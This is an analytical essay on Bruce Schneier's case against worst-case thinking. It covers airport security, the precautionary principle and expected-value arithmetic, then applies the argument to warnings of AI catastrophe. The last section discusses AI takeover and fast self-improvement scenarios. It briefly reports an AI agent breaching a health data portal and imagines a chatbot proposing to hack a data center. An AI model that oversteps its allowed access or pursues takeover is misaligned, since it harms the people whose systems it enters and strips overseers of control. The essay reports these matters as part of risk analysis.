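# Bruce Schneier's case against worst-case thinking, and its bearing on AI risk

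## What does the essay argue, and where did the argument come from?

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist and writer. In May 2010, when he was chief security technology officer at the British telecoms company BT, CNN published his opinion piece *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*. He argued that governments make bad security policy when they plan around the most frightening thing they can imagine and stop asking how likely it is. The piece is about terrorism, but people now argue in much the same way about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

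Schneier opens the essay with a story from a recent security conference. The moderator asked a panel of cybersecurity leaders for their nightmare scenarios, and they named predictable attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system, perhaps combined with a physical attack. When Schneier's turn came, he answered, "My nightmare scenario is that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios."

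Schneier defines worst-case thinking as "imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were a certainty." He objects to the second step, in which a planner treats a small or unknown chance as though it were 100 percent. Plenty of sensible people take only the first step, as when they imagine a fire and buy insurance.

Schneier calls this an extension of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for protecting against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio version, from a 1992 UN declaration on the environment, holds only that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. The Wingspread version, which a group of environmental advocates and scholars wrote in 1998, puts more weight on taking measures. Neither version requires assuming that the harm is certain,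 so Schneier's word "extension" is accurate.

### The four objections

Schneier's first objection is that worst-case thinking counts only half of the costs and benefits. A planner who looks only at what could go wrong ignores the benefits of the rejected option. Later in the essay, Schneier disputes the saying that you can't be too careful. His examples of excessive care are refusing to fly because planes crash and locking your children in the house because predators exist. Both avoid a small danger by giving up something worth far more. His wording assumes that the dangers are "extreme but improbable," so the objection won't persuade a reader who disputes that they are improbable.

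Schneier's second objection is that worst-case thinking begs the question by assuming that whoever proposes an action must prove the nightmare impossible. Almost nothing people do could pass that test. He rejects the demand for proof of zero risk, but near the end of the essay he writes that anyone who wants a change should have to justify it over the status quo. That would apply to a new airport rule as much as to a new power plant.

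Third, worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant a country could run short of power and slide into anarchy. Saddam Hussein might have used the nuclear weapons he might have had, but an invasion of Iraq might set off violence across the Middle East. Schneier's most recent example was the eruption of an Icelandic volcano the month before, which closed much of Europe's airspace for a little over a week and stranded more than 8.5 million passengers (Alexander, 2013, *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation*). Planes that fly through ash may crash, but if they are grounded, organs will not reach transplant patients in time. The Cato Institute's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) makes the same complaint about the precautionary principle, which it says "forbids all courses of action, including inaction."

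When Schneier posted the essay on his blog as *Worst-Case Thinking*, one reader replied within the hour that his first and third objections are the same. The reader had a point, because two people who each do a different half of the cost-benefit analysis will reach opposite conclusions.

In practice one side usually wins, because some fears are easier to exaggerate. Schneier writes that fear of terrorism outweighs fear for privacy and almost everything else. His other examples are technology that people find hard to understand, nuclear weapons, threats to children and "annihilating the planet." As a rule of thumb, he says, any fear that would make a good movie plot lends itself to worst-case thinking.

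The fourth objection is that worst-case thinking validates ignorance by drawing attention away from what people know and toward what they don't know and can only imagine. Schneier's example is Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, who in February 2002 told reporters about "unknown unknowns," the things we do not know that we don't know. The sociologist Frank Furedi describes the exchange in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009). A questioner had asked whether Rumsfeld had any evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and Rumsfeld answered that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is often fair as a point of logic, but Schneier objects that officials fill the gap in evidence with imagination and treat the result as a reason to act, when the lack of evidence ought to make them doubt.

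Schneier then makes his most serious charge, that worst-case thinking can cause dangerous escalation. If you can't wait for a smoking gun, you act as if the gun were about to go off. The image comes from the run-up to the Iraq war, when President Bush warned that the smoking gun might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. So worst-case thinking can make people timid enough to ground planes, but it can also lead them to start a war.

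Schneier's essay is a newspaper-style opinion piece on terrorism policy, under a thousand words long, and its main example is airport security. Although he argues for calculation, he reports no studies and estimates no probabilities. He does not mention AI, which he wrote about later. The closest he comes is two asides about dangers to the whole planet. One is the phrase "annihilating the planet", which linked to a news story about a new particle accelerator. CNN removed the links, but Schneier's newsletter version (2010) keeps them. The other aside concerns Stephen Hawking, who had warned against trying to contact aliens because they might be hostile. Schneier asks whether Hawking would also like to switch off the world's television broadcasts. (A blog reader pointed out that Hawking was worried about deliberate, targeted signals, which aliens would be much more likely to pick up.) Schneier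 gives no reason in either aside to think the danger is small.

### Security theater and movie-plot threats

By 2010 Schneier had been making parts of this case for at least seven years. Popik's *Security Theater* traces the phrase "security theater" to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003), which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality." Schneier gives examples in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009). Guards in office lobbies check photo IDs, though nobody has explained how this makes the building safer. National Guard troops carried unloaded guns in American airports in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The phrase caught on enough that in 2007 Kip Hawley, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, used it to describe his own agency's ban on cigarette lighters.

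Schneier thinks some security theater has value. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes a maternity ward that fitted newborns with radio tags to stop kidnappers. He put a baby's chance of abduction at 1 in 375,000, compared with 1 in 145 for infant death, so the tags addressed a tiny risk. But people act on how safe they feel, and he concluded that workable security decisions must take that feeling into account.

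Schneier uses the term "movie-plot threat" for a vivid, highly specific attack scenario that draws attention and money away from broader defenses. His examples in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) include anthrax from crop dusters and "terrorist scuba divers armed with almanacs." A defense against one plot works only if the defender guesses right. If a city spends billions protecting its subways and terrorists bomb a bus, the money is wasted, and the spending may even have led them to choose the bus. Officials buy such defenses anyway, partly because voters can see them and partly because everyone in charge of security expects to be judged in hindsight, as when the public asks after an attack on a chemical plant why nobody guarded such plants.

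He later put numbers on this, in October 2009, when he came across a proposal for round-the-clock police protection of Penn State University's football stadium. Schneier guessed that the United States has about 200,000 comparable places where crowds gather. Posting five officers at each would take a million police and, at $100,000 per officer, cost $100 billion a year. The spending would also achieve little. He wrote that defending five targets seriously limits what terrorists can do if there are only seven, but they won't notice if there are a million.

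He also made a running joke of it. In April 2006 he announced a Movie-Plot Threat Contest in his newsletter, asking readers for the most unlikely yet plausible attack that 20 to 30 unskilled people could carry out with $500,000 (Schneier, 2006). The winner proposed crashing a plane full of explosives into the Grand Coulee Dam (Schneier, 2007). The contest was still running in 2010, when the newsletter issue that carried the worst-case essay also listed that year's semifinalists.

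### The Christmas 2009 bombing

In an aside in the same April 2006 newsletter, Schneier wrote that we should all be glad Richard Reid wasn't the "underwear bomber." Reid had tried to blow up a plane with a bomb in his shoe, and millions of travelers had to take off their shoes as a result. On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab boarded Northwest flight 253 in Amsterdam with the explosive PETN in his underwear. It failed to go off properly, and the other passengers subdued him.

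Schneier wrote two columns about the attack, both dated January 7, 2010. In *Our Reaction Is the Real Security Failure* (2010), he argues that the checkpoint worked. Because screeners look for ordinary bombs, the bomb-maker had to give up a timer or a reliable detonator and use a syringe and 20 minutes in the lavatory instead. The failures came earlier, when the United States gave Abdulmutallab a visa and nobody followed up on a warning from his father. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, similarly found in *Homeland Security* (2010) that failures in the use of the terrorist watchlist had contributed to the attack.

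The government, however, responded mostly to the details of the plot. It announced extra screening for travelers from 14 countries, restrictions on passengers in the last hour of a flight, and many more full-body scanners. The scanners are the best evidence for Schneier's case because the GAO checked the figures independently. In *Aviation Security*, Steve Lord of the GAO (2010) told Congress that the TSA had raised its planned purchase from 878 machines to 1,800. At about $170,000 each, the extra 922 would cost some $157 million, and Lord estimated that the additional staff could cost up to $2.4 billion over the machines' working life. It was unclear whether a scanner would have detected the Christmas bomb. The TSA had not done a cost-benefit analysis of either the original or the enlarged plan, although the GAO had recommended in October 2009 that it do so for new screening technology.

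That is close to a textbook case of Schneier's first objection, though it doesn't quite prove that the money was wasted. TSA officials expected the scanners to find liquids and nonmetallic objects in general, not only underwear bombs. They also said the machines had matched physical pat-downs in tests while taking 20 seconds instead of two minutes. Lord found that nobody had weighed these benefits against the cost. Still, by November Schneier (2010), in *A Waste of Money and Time*, could add another tactic to his history of airport security. Terrorists had moved from box cutters to shoes, then liquids, then underwear, and had now put a bomb in a printer cartridge.

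He wants the money spent instead on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot turns out to be. His favorite example is the group that planned to bring down airliners with liquid explosives. The police arrested them in London before they got near an airport, and would have done the same if they had planned to use powders in a shopping mall. The line between broad and specific defenses is not always clear. Schneier credits only two changes with making air travel safer since 2001, passengers who fight back and reinforced cockpit doors. The doors are plainly a response to that year's attacks, though they work against a hijacker with any weapon.

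Schneier's broader advice, in *Stop the Panic on Air Security* (2010), is to look for what many rare events have in common and aim countermeasures at that. He says people find this hard because they judge risk by stories, so a spectacular failed bombing frightens them more than the 38,000 deaths a year on American roads.

Schneier had already discussed the psychology in more detail in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009). The Department of Homeland Security had hired novelists for a day to dream up attacks, an exercise he called "embarrassing." People think a danger is more likely when they can easily think of an example, and novelists are good at creating memorable examples. Schneier also argues that people given a list of 137 possible attacks will think the overall danger is greater, even if they find the number absurd. This is plausible, but he is extrapolating.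 The column was prompted by Magne Jørgensen's four experiments on software engineers, which found that more risk analysis can make people *more* optimistic about their projects. Schneier infers the opposite effect for terrorism without an experiment of his own.

He then concedes, in a passage the CNN piece leaves out, that brainstorming scenarios has some use in counterterrorism, since it can lead to new insights and a more intelligent analysis of particular risks. He says the harm comes from relying on it too much. His own underwear joke fits this rather well. It anticipated the right plot by more than three years, but nothing at the time distinguished that plot from the hundreds of others people had imagined.

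### What Schneier took from Furedi

The airport material is Schneier's own, but the vocabulary of the 2010 essay and a good part of its fourth objection come from Frank Furedi, then a professor at the University of Kent. On April 19, 2010, while the ash cloud was still over Europe, Furedi published *This shutdown is about more than volcanic ash* (2010). He contrasted risk assessment, which tries to calculate the probability of different outcomes, with worst-case thinking, which rests on "an act of imagination" and invites "social paralysis." Ten days later Schneier quoted the column at length in *Frank Furedi on Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) and called it a nice essay. Schneier's own essay followed within two weeks, and its opening paragraphs mention both imagination and social paralysis.

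Several of Schneier's readers objected to the ash example because ash had stopped jet engines in flight. A British Airways 747 once lost all four engines near Jakarta and glided until the crew could restart them. Other readers said that nobody knew how much ash was safe, so there was no probability to calculate. Furedi had said he knew nothing about ash and aircraft, yet he still judged the ban a product of fantasy. Schneier is more careful and uses the volcano only to show that one can tell a frightening story on either side.

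The long quotation from Furedi in the CNN piece follows the wording of his 2009 paper almost exactly. The paper is a work of cultural criticism about much more than terrorism. Furedi argues that Western societies have moved from probabilistic risk assessment, in which people ask how likely a harm is, to a possibilistic kind, in which they ask only what could go wrong. He observes that the answer to the second question is always "everything." He blames the shift on a loss of confidence in knowledge. Once people believe that the worst dangers are unknowable, a lack of evidence no longer reassures them, and they may even take it as a sign of how bad things are.

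Furedi finds the same reasoning on both sides of politics. Environmentalists say society cannot wait for proof of irreversible damage, and the Bush administration said it could not wait for proof about Iraq. Furedi draws on work by Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, who compared Bush's warnings with those of a European environment commissioner and found them strikingly alike. On this account, the precautionary principle raises the stakes until immediate action looks like the only responsible choice, rather than making anyone cautious. Schneier's point about escalation and his use of Rumsfeld both closely resemble passages in Furedi's work.

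Schneier writes in the essay that "our society no longer has the ability to calculate probabilities." At least one blog reader took this as Schneier's own view and replied that nobody ever had that ability for unique events. Read alongside Furedi's paper, the sentence more likely summarizes what opponents of probabilistic thinking believe.

Furedi's evidence is mostly quotations. He shows that officials, activists and consultants talked in possibilistic terms, but not that they ignored probabilities when they made decisions. His longest case study, the millennium bug, has a bigger gap. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars to fix computers that might misread the year 2000, while a well-known Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States. Furedi treats the episode as a panic without asking whether the repairs were the reason so little went wrong.

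Furedi did not invent the word "possibilistic" either. He takes it from Lee Clarke, an American sociologist who defends the idea in *Worst Cases* (2005). Schneier links the term to a page on the website of Clarke's publisher, very probably *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, but he never names Clarke. Clarke wants to keep probability but balance it with attention to consequences. Air travelers do this when they accept that a crash is very unlikely but keep in mind how badly a serious failure at cruising height would end. His other example is life insurance. Hardly anyone who buys it expects to die that day, and we tend to think worse of people who don't buy it.

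## When is reasoning from the worst case a mistake?

Whether a public precaution is worth the money depends on its price, the size of the possible loss, the probability of that loss and how much of the risk the precaution removes. Probability matters in life insurance too. Someone sure of dying this year would pay almost the full value of a policy, while ordinary buyers pay a premium related to their odds of dying.

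### A worked example

The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose a measure costs C = $1 billion a year and removes a share r = 0.5 of the risk of a disaster that would cost L = $100 billion. If the disaster has a probability p of happening in any one year, the measure saves an expected r × p × L. It breaks even when that saving equals its cost, so the break-even probability is

C / (rL) = $1 billion / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 2% a year.

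If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the measure saves an expected $5 million a year and wastes the other $995 million. A planner who treats the disaster as certain would think the measure justifies spending up to $50 billion, which is the kind of mistake Schneier objects to. He also objects to counting only half the costs and benefits, so C has to include whatever people give up for the measure as well as the money they spend on it.

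If the loss L is instead the extinction of humanity, it comes to $80 quadrillion. That counts 8 billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the value US regulators put on a life when they assess safety rules. The break-even probability falls to 1 in 40 million. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the measure was a waste of money against the smaller loss, but against extinction it would save an expected $4 trillion a year for $1 billion.

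The $80 quadrillion figure shouldn't be taken literally, since it is several hundred times what the world produces in a year and leaves out everyone who would have been born later. But even cutting it a thousandfold only raises the break-even probability to 1 in 40,000. So calling an outcome "improbable" can settle an argument about airport scanners, but an argument about extinction also requires saying how improbable it is, which Schneier never does.

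This seems to hand victory to whoever has the biggest nightmare. A reader of Schneier's blog called HJohn saw the problem in 2010 and used a comet as his example. Multiply a near-infinite loss by any probability at all, and comet defense beats every other use of money. His answer was that the sum must also include whether the defense would work and what it would cost. If a comet shield is useless, r is close to zero and no probability is high enough to justify building it. (The example has aged a little. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.)

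A measure that does work may still be dangerous. Suppose it carries a countervailing risk, a probability q each year of causing a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent. Its net benefit is then

(rp − q)L − C.

When extinction is at stake, C hardly matters. It could change the decision only if rp exceeded q by less than about 1 in 80 million. Otherwise the decision depends on whether rp is bigger than q, that is, whether the measure removes more risk than it adds. With p at 1 in 10,000, rp is 1 in 20,000. If q is 1 in 40,000, the measure is worth about $2 trillion a year. If q is 1 in 10,000, it does an expected $4 trillion of harm. A worse catastrophe would enlarge both figures but wouldn't change the decision.

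This makes Schneier's third objection precise. A planner who imagines the disaster sets p at 1 and ignores q, while an opponent who imagines the precaution going wrong sets q at 1 and ignores p. Both get an enormous number, but the planner's favors the precaution and the opponent's counts against it.

### Precaution and the Iraq war

*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) applied this kind of test to a real decision four years before Schneier's essay. Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who works on environmental risk, argued that the Bush administration's 2002 security strategy was the precautionary principle applied to terrorism, although the administration's chief of regulatory policy had compared that principle to a unicorn. The strategy also shifted the burden of proof to Saddam Hussein, who had to show that he had no weapons of mass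 destruction. This was close to impossible, because if he had handed some over, people would have suspected him of hiding more, and if he had denied having any, they would have accused him of stonewalling.

Stern and Wiener weigh the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, against the costs plus the countervailing risks. They do not dismiss a threat just because it is unlikely. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people means an expected 5,000 deaths a year, so even a small chance of Iraqi weapons might have justified a war that was cheap and safe.

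By June 2005, one running count put civilian deaths in the Iraq war at about 24,000, and a household survey had already estimated 100,000 or more. The occupation helped Al Qaeda find recruits, and thieves took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed. Stern and Wiener point out that the danger of weapons reaching terrorists in the chaos would have been greater if Iraq had really had weapons of mass destruction. Establishing whether the weapons existed was therefore not enough to decide whether to invade, though people on both sides of the debate treated that as the question. A real threat isn't sufficient reason to act, because the action may make things worse, and an uncertain threat can be worth acting on if the downsides of acting are small enough.

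Stern and Wiener show that the invasion had serious foreseeable dangers, and they found no sign that anyone in government had weighed them systematically beforehand. They do not quantify the countervailing risks as a whole or call the war a clear mistake.

Their evidence also suggests that calculation is not always the cure. Shortly before the invasion, three economists (Davis, Murphy and Topel) compared the war with containing Saddam Hussein and found war much the better option. They forecast $125 billion in spending and 35,000 deaths over about 30 years, but a later tally by Wallsten and Kosec reached $268 billion and 32,000 deaths within the first two to three years. The economists had left out the countervailing risks, which people can overlook in a formal analysis as easily as when they imagine the worst case.

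Stern and Wiener also describe a bias that Schneier's essay leaves out. People tend to underrate rare catastrophes until one happens, and then overrate them. The United States had paid little attention to hijacking before 2001, partly because nobody had hijacked an American plane since 1986.

### When nobody knows the odds

Oil had been pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from a BP well for about three weeks when Schneier posted his essay, and several readers brought up the spill. Neal Lester called it the counterexample, because an industry had dismissed a perhaps inevitable event as unthinkable. LynnG agreed with the essay's logic but had seen people misuse it to avoid sensible preparations, and wondered whether BP's executives had done the same.

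A reader called kangaroo made the most basic objection, arguing that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events, and that making one up is worse than admitting ignorance because people forget they made it up. Kangaroo's example was the formula banks used to price mortgage securities before the financial crisis, which was beautiful mathematics built on assumptions that had no connection with reality.

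Carlo Graziani defended Schneier. He wrote that the problem was that the oil companies benefited from poor preparation while other people bore much of the losses, so the companies' decision may have been rational for them. He also argued that people have to estimate unknown probabilities anyway, and can give honest upper and lower bounds if they can't give a single figure. Kangaroo was not persuaded, because a bound isn't valid if it rests on false assumptions.

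Suppose that, in the worked example, we know only that p is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That whole range is below the 2% break-even point for the $100 billion disaster, so the measure is not worth taking, but it is above the 1 in 40 million break-even point for extinction, so there the measure is worth taking. Very rough bounds are enough if they are well clear of the break-even point. They are much less useful when there is a countervailing risk, because the ranges for rp and q may overlap, and then the answer depends on whose guess you believe. Graziani's method therefore works well for most ordinary precautions, and kangaroo's objection is strongest where the precaution could itself be catastrophic.

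Clarke, the defender of possibilistic thinking, shares kangaroo's doubts. Idiolect's blog post *Probability/Possibility* (2005) quotes him arguing that there are no "average events" among real disasters. He also thinks probabilities are too comforting, because almost any particular disaster is unlikely, and that governments have an interest in offering that comfort. He has a point, since a country that faces a thousand independent disasters, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening this year, has a 63% chance of suffering at least one. But that is a probability calculation, and it supports Schneier's preference for spending on emergency response over guarding against each plot separately.

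Hurricane Katrina is a doubtful example for Clarke's side too, because officials could have prepared for it by taking the ordinary odds seriously. Clarke himself calls it "predictable and predicted," and his book described the flooding of New Orleans before it happened in 2005. *Short Cuts*, in the London Review of Books, describes an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which officials rehearsed a storm that sent water over the levees the year before Katrina.

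Clarke's approach is more useful for working out how a disaster might unfold. Clarke explains in *Worst Case Disasters of the Past* that maybe a dozen things had to go wrong before two Boeing 747s collided on Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. Preventing any one of them would have prevented the crash. A planner can look for ways to interrupt such a sequence without knowing how likely the whole sequence is.

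Clarke wants to keep probability alongside worst-case thinking, so he isn't really defending what Schneier attacks. But he still has trouble deciding what to worry about first, because a list of things that could happen isn't ranked by importance. He suggests thinking of nursing homes as excellent terrorist targets, and the London Review of Books columnist reasonably asked how many other priorities we should set aside to prepare for the worst.

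### The argument from ruin

Some writers defend acting as if particular dangers were sure to happen. The best-known defense is *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014). Nassim Taleb, the lead author, is known for writing about rare, extreme events. The paper starts with a gambler who loses everything and can't return to the table. It uses "ruin" to mean a loss that nobody can recover from, such as the extinction of a species.

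If we accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin because it is small, we will accept the next one for the same reason. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable," which is almost word for word what Schneier calls a mistake.

The conclusion holds for a policy of taking such risks forever, but any one of them is still a 1-in-10,000 risk. The total also doesn't always approach certainty. If people learn from experience and each risk is half the size of the one before, a series that starts at 1 in 10,000 never adds up to more than 1 in 5,000. So the argument is a good reason to add up repeated risks instead of approving them one at a time, but not to set p at 1.

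Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit, however unlikely the ruin. In the formula, the break-even probability drops to zero. But a precaution with its own small risk of ruin then also has infinite expected harm. Since both expected harms are infinite, the only way to choose is to go back to asking whether rp is bigger than q.

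Taleb and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that action against a real threat of ruin may create new systemic risks, and they recommend removing the dangerous activity over adding a new intervention. But stopping an activity can be risky too. Supporters of genetically modified crops argue that people may starve without them. Taleb and colleagues call this argument deceitful, like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also say that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that the United States burns over 40% of its corn crop as fuel. This second reply is much better because it gives a reason to think the risk of going without the crops is small.

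Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and that nobody could undo. It doesn't cover crossing the road, because your death wouldn't make anyone else's more likely. They also exclude vaccines, as well as nuclear power in small quantities, because the damage from a nuclear accident would stay local. Almost everything in Schneier's essay falls outside the principle too, including plane crashes, child abductions and a meltdown at a single power plant. For all of these they would use ordinary risk management, much as he would. Their disagreement with him is about dangers to the whole planet, which he mentions only in passing.

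Schneier complains that worst-case thinkers turn ignorance into a call to action, but ignorance is sometimes a reason to act, if the stakes are high enough. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly risk of ruin at 1 in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The average risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Ignorance is also a reason to worry more about the side effects of acting.

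### Precautions with worst cases of their own

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more limited rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. This would be absurd as a general rule, so Gardiner restricts it to cases that meet conditions taken from John Rawls. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

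Refusing to fly fails this test, because we know roughly how often planes crash and travelers care a good deal about reaching their destinations. Deciding what counts as realistic is harder. Curry (2019) describes one possible standard, which Betz used in work on climate change and which treats a possibility as serious if it is consistent with our relevant background knowledge. That would rule out perpetual motion, but it would let in many possibilities that nobody has managed to exclude. Narrowing the list further requires some sense of how likely they are, and the rule was supposed to work without that information.

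The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, that precautions carry worst cases of their own. If regulators test new drugs for longer, they protect patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

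Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. This is a fair reply to his everyday examples, since a delay in approving a drug won't end civilization, but it doesn't help with a precaution that might. Gardiner's rule has trouble with the same case, because it needs a cautious option whose worst outcome people could live with, and there isn't one if every option could end in catastrophe. Sunstein does accept some precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he supports an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the gravest dangers when nobody can assign probabilities, so long as the precautions don't create catastrophic risks themselves.

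### Examining the worst case

These objections still leave room for thinking about worst cases. Stern and Wiener call it important for sound policy and object only to acting on worst cases alone. Some readers of Schneier's blog made the same distinction in more practical terms. One, called Rookie, said he would happily tell his chief executive about electromagnetic pulses and ninjas, and then explain why the company shouldn't spend much on either. John F pointed out that a plan for who takes charge after a disaster requires only working hours and paper, while shelters against a comet would cost billions.

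The formula supports his view. Suppose a planning exercise costs $1 million and removes 1% of the risk of the $100 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the disaster has at least a 0.1% chance of happening each year, compared with 2% for the billion-dollar measure. The exercise does have a hidden drawback if, as Schneier fears, a vivid scenario makes everyone involved overestimate the disaster's likelihood.

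Engineers routinely avoid this mistake. They test products under extreme conditions without assuming that every customer will face those conditions. A reader called badger, who had worked in manufacturing, explained that if a company promises a product will work from −40°C to 85°C, it tests the product at both extremes to find faults while it can still fix them.

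## Does the argument count against warnings of AI catastrophe?

Critics of AI warnings often sound like Schneier, but the best-known of them do not appear to have taken the argument from his 2010 essay. The closest match is Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a draft he posted on the Technology Liberation Front in 2022, uses the phrase "worst case thinking," which he says paralyzes regulators who want to play it safe. He gives no source for the phrase.

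Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, cited Schneier's book *Liars and Outliers* for the point that police agencies tend to exaggerate threats and overspend on security. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, listed one of Schneier's articles on internet-connected devices as an example of alarm about new technology. Thierer relies mostly on Cass Sunstein and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whereas Schneier relied on Frank Furedi. Schneier isn't responsible for how Thierer applies his own argument to AI, even though the two men's arguments are similar.

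### Learning from mistakes

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that policies built on worst cases prevent the best cases from happening. Some of the harms are familiar, such as lost products, higher prices and fewer jobs. He also worries that people will stop learning. Wildavsky had written that if you can do nothing without first knowing how it will turn out, you can't do anything. Thierer gives the example of schools that took down tall climbing frames to prevent injuries. According to research he cites, children hurt in a fall before the age of nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers.

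The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of AI takeover to a wide audience, had already given the obvious reply. He wrote in 2002 that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error," because nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

Thierer quotes this line and answers that it doesn't make the precautionary principle the right default. He points out that Bostrom thinks stopping technological development would require nearly halting invention everywhere, which would be a catastrophe too. Bostrom prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones. But he also discusses surveillance and enforcement powerful enough to stop anyone who tries something destructive, and a government with those powers would be a serious risk of its own.

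Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, made the more alarming proposal in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center and run some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban. Thierer overstates this when he describes Yudkowsky as suggesting airstrikes on data centers, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. Even so, the risk of nuclear war has to be counted when weighing the proposal.

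Thierer accepts some precaution for "killer robots," meaning weapons that choose their own targets, because the danger is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. His 2022 draft reserves the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb." Because of the "or," this list, read literally, covers any irreversible catastrophe, including extinction by a superintelligence, however unlikely. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* summarizes his test with an "and" instead, so that the consequences must be irreversible, immediate and catastrophic. Superintelligence would not meet that test until it was nearly here, which would leave little time for precautions.

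Most AI failures are survivable, so trial and error still has a large role. Thierer's method could prevent a catastrophe if similar but smaller failures come first. It would fail if a much more capable system went wrong in a way that weaker systems never had. Bostrom's reply is therefore a good reason not to rely on trial and error alone, though it doesn't show that any particular restriction is worth its risks.

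### Film plots

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a background in computer science, makes a complaint closer to Schneier's about movie-plot threats, though he doesn't mention Schneier either. In his 2024 essay for Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he objects that the stories are too simple. He doesn't dismiss the warnings as science fiction, since talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. His example is the film *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes in minutes, with a team of about six. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and they refined their methods over months.

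Lee thinks the same taste for turning points led Bostrom to imagine an AI improving itself into a superintelligence within days or even minutes. By 2024 AI was already helping to build AI, without any such jump. Lee counted more than 30 places where Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models described using earlier models to filter or produce training data. Yet the paper credited 736 people, up from about 170 for Llama 2. Lee predicted that AI might write 80 to 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years, but that companies would keep hiring people to oversee the work for many years, and perhaps always.

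This has held up fairly well. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. (The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to square with the October report.)

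But the evidence so far fits both Lee's view and his opponents'. One reader commented on his essay that self-improvement will take over only once the last few human bottlenecks are gone, which means progress should look gradual until then. And the bottlenecks are shrinking. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

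Lee also doubts that a single AI could take over, because companies run many copies of each model and people could use their own copies to defend themselves. He says a chess player with good software has a much fairer fight against a machine. This is reasonable if the defending copies are reliable. But copies of one model are likely to share its flaws, so their failures would not be independent.

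Lee's least accurate forecasts have been about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He expected people to make the big decisions themselves and leave only short-term tactics to the machine. He imagined a science chatbot telling its user that an experiment would go faster if they hacked into someone else's data center, and wrote that there would be "no reason to give it the power" to do so. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

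Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the charge that doom sounds like a film by saying that people struggle to believe in an unthinkable disaster even after it has begun. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the passage, which discusses Chernobyl and the *Titanic*. Schneier says that vivid stories make people overestimate danger. Both claims are probably true, but neither changes how likely any particular disaster is.

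Schneier's preference for defenses that work against any plot is more useful here. A policy that helps only if AI becomes superintelligent over a weekend does poorly by that standard. Testing AI agents, monitoring what they do and securing the computers they could attack would help in most scenarios, including less dramatic ones.

### Guessed probabilities

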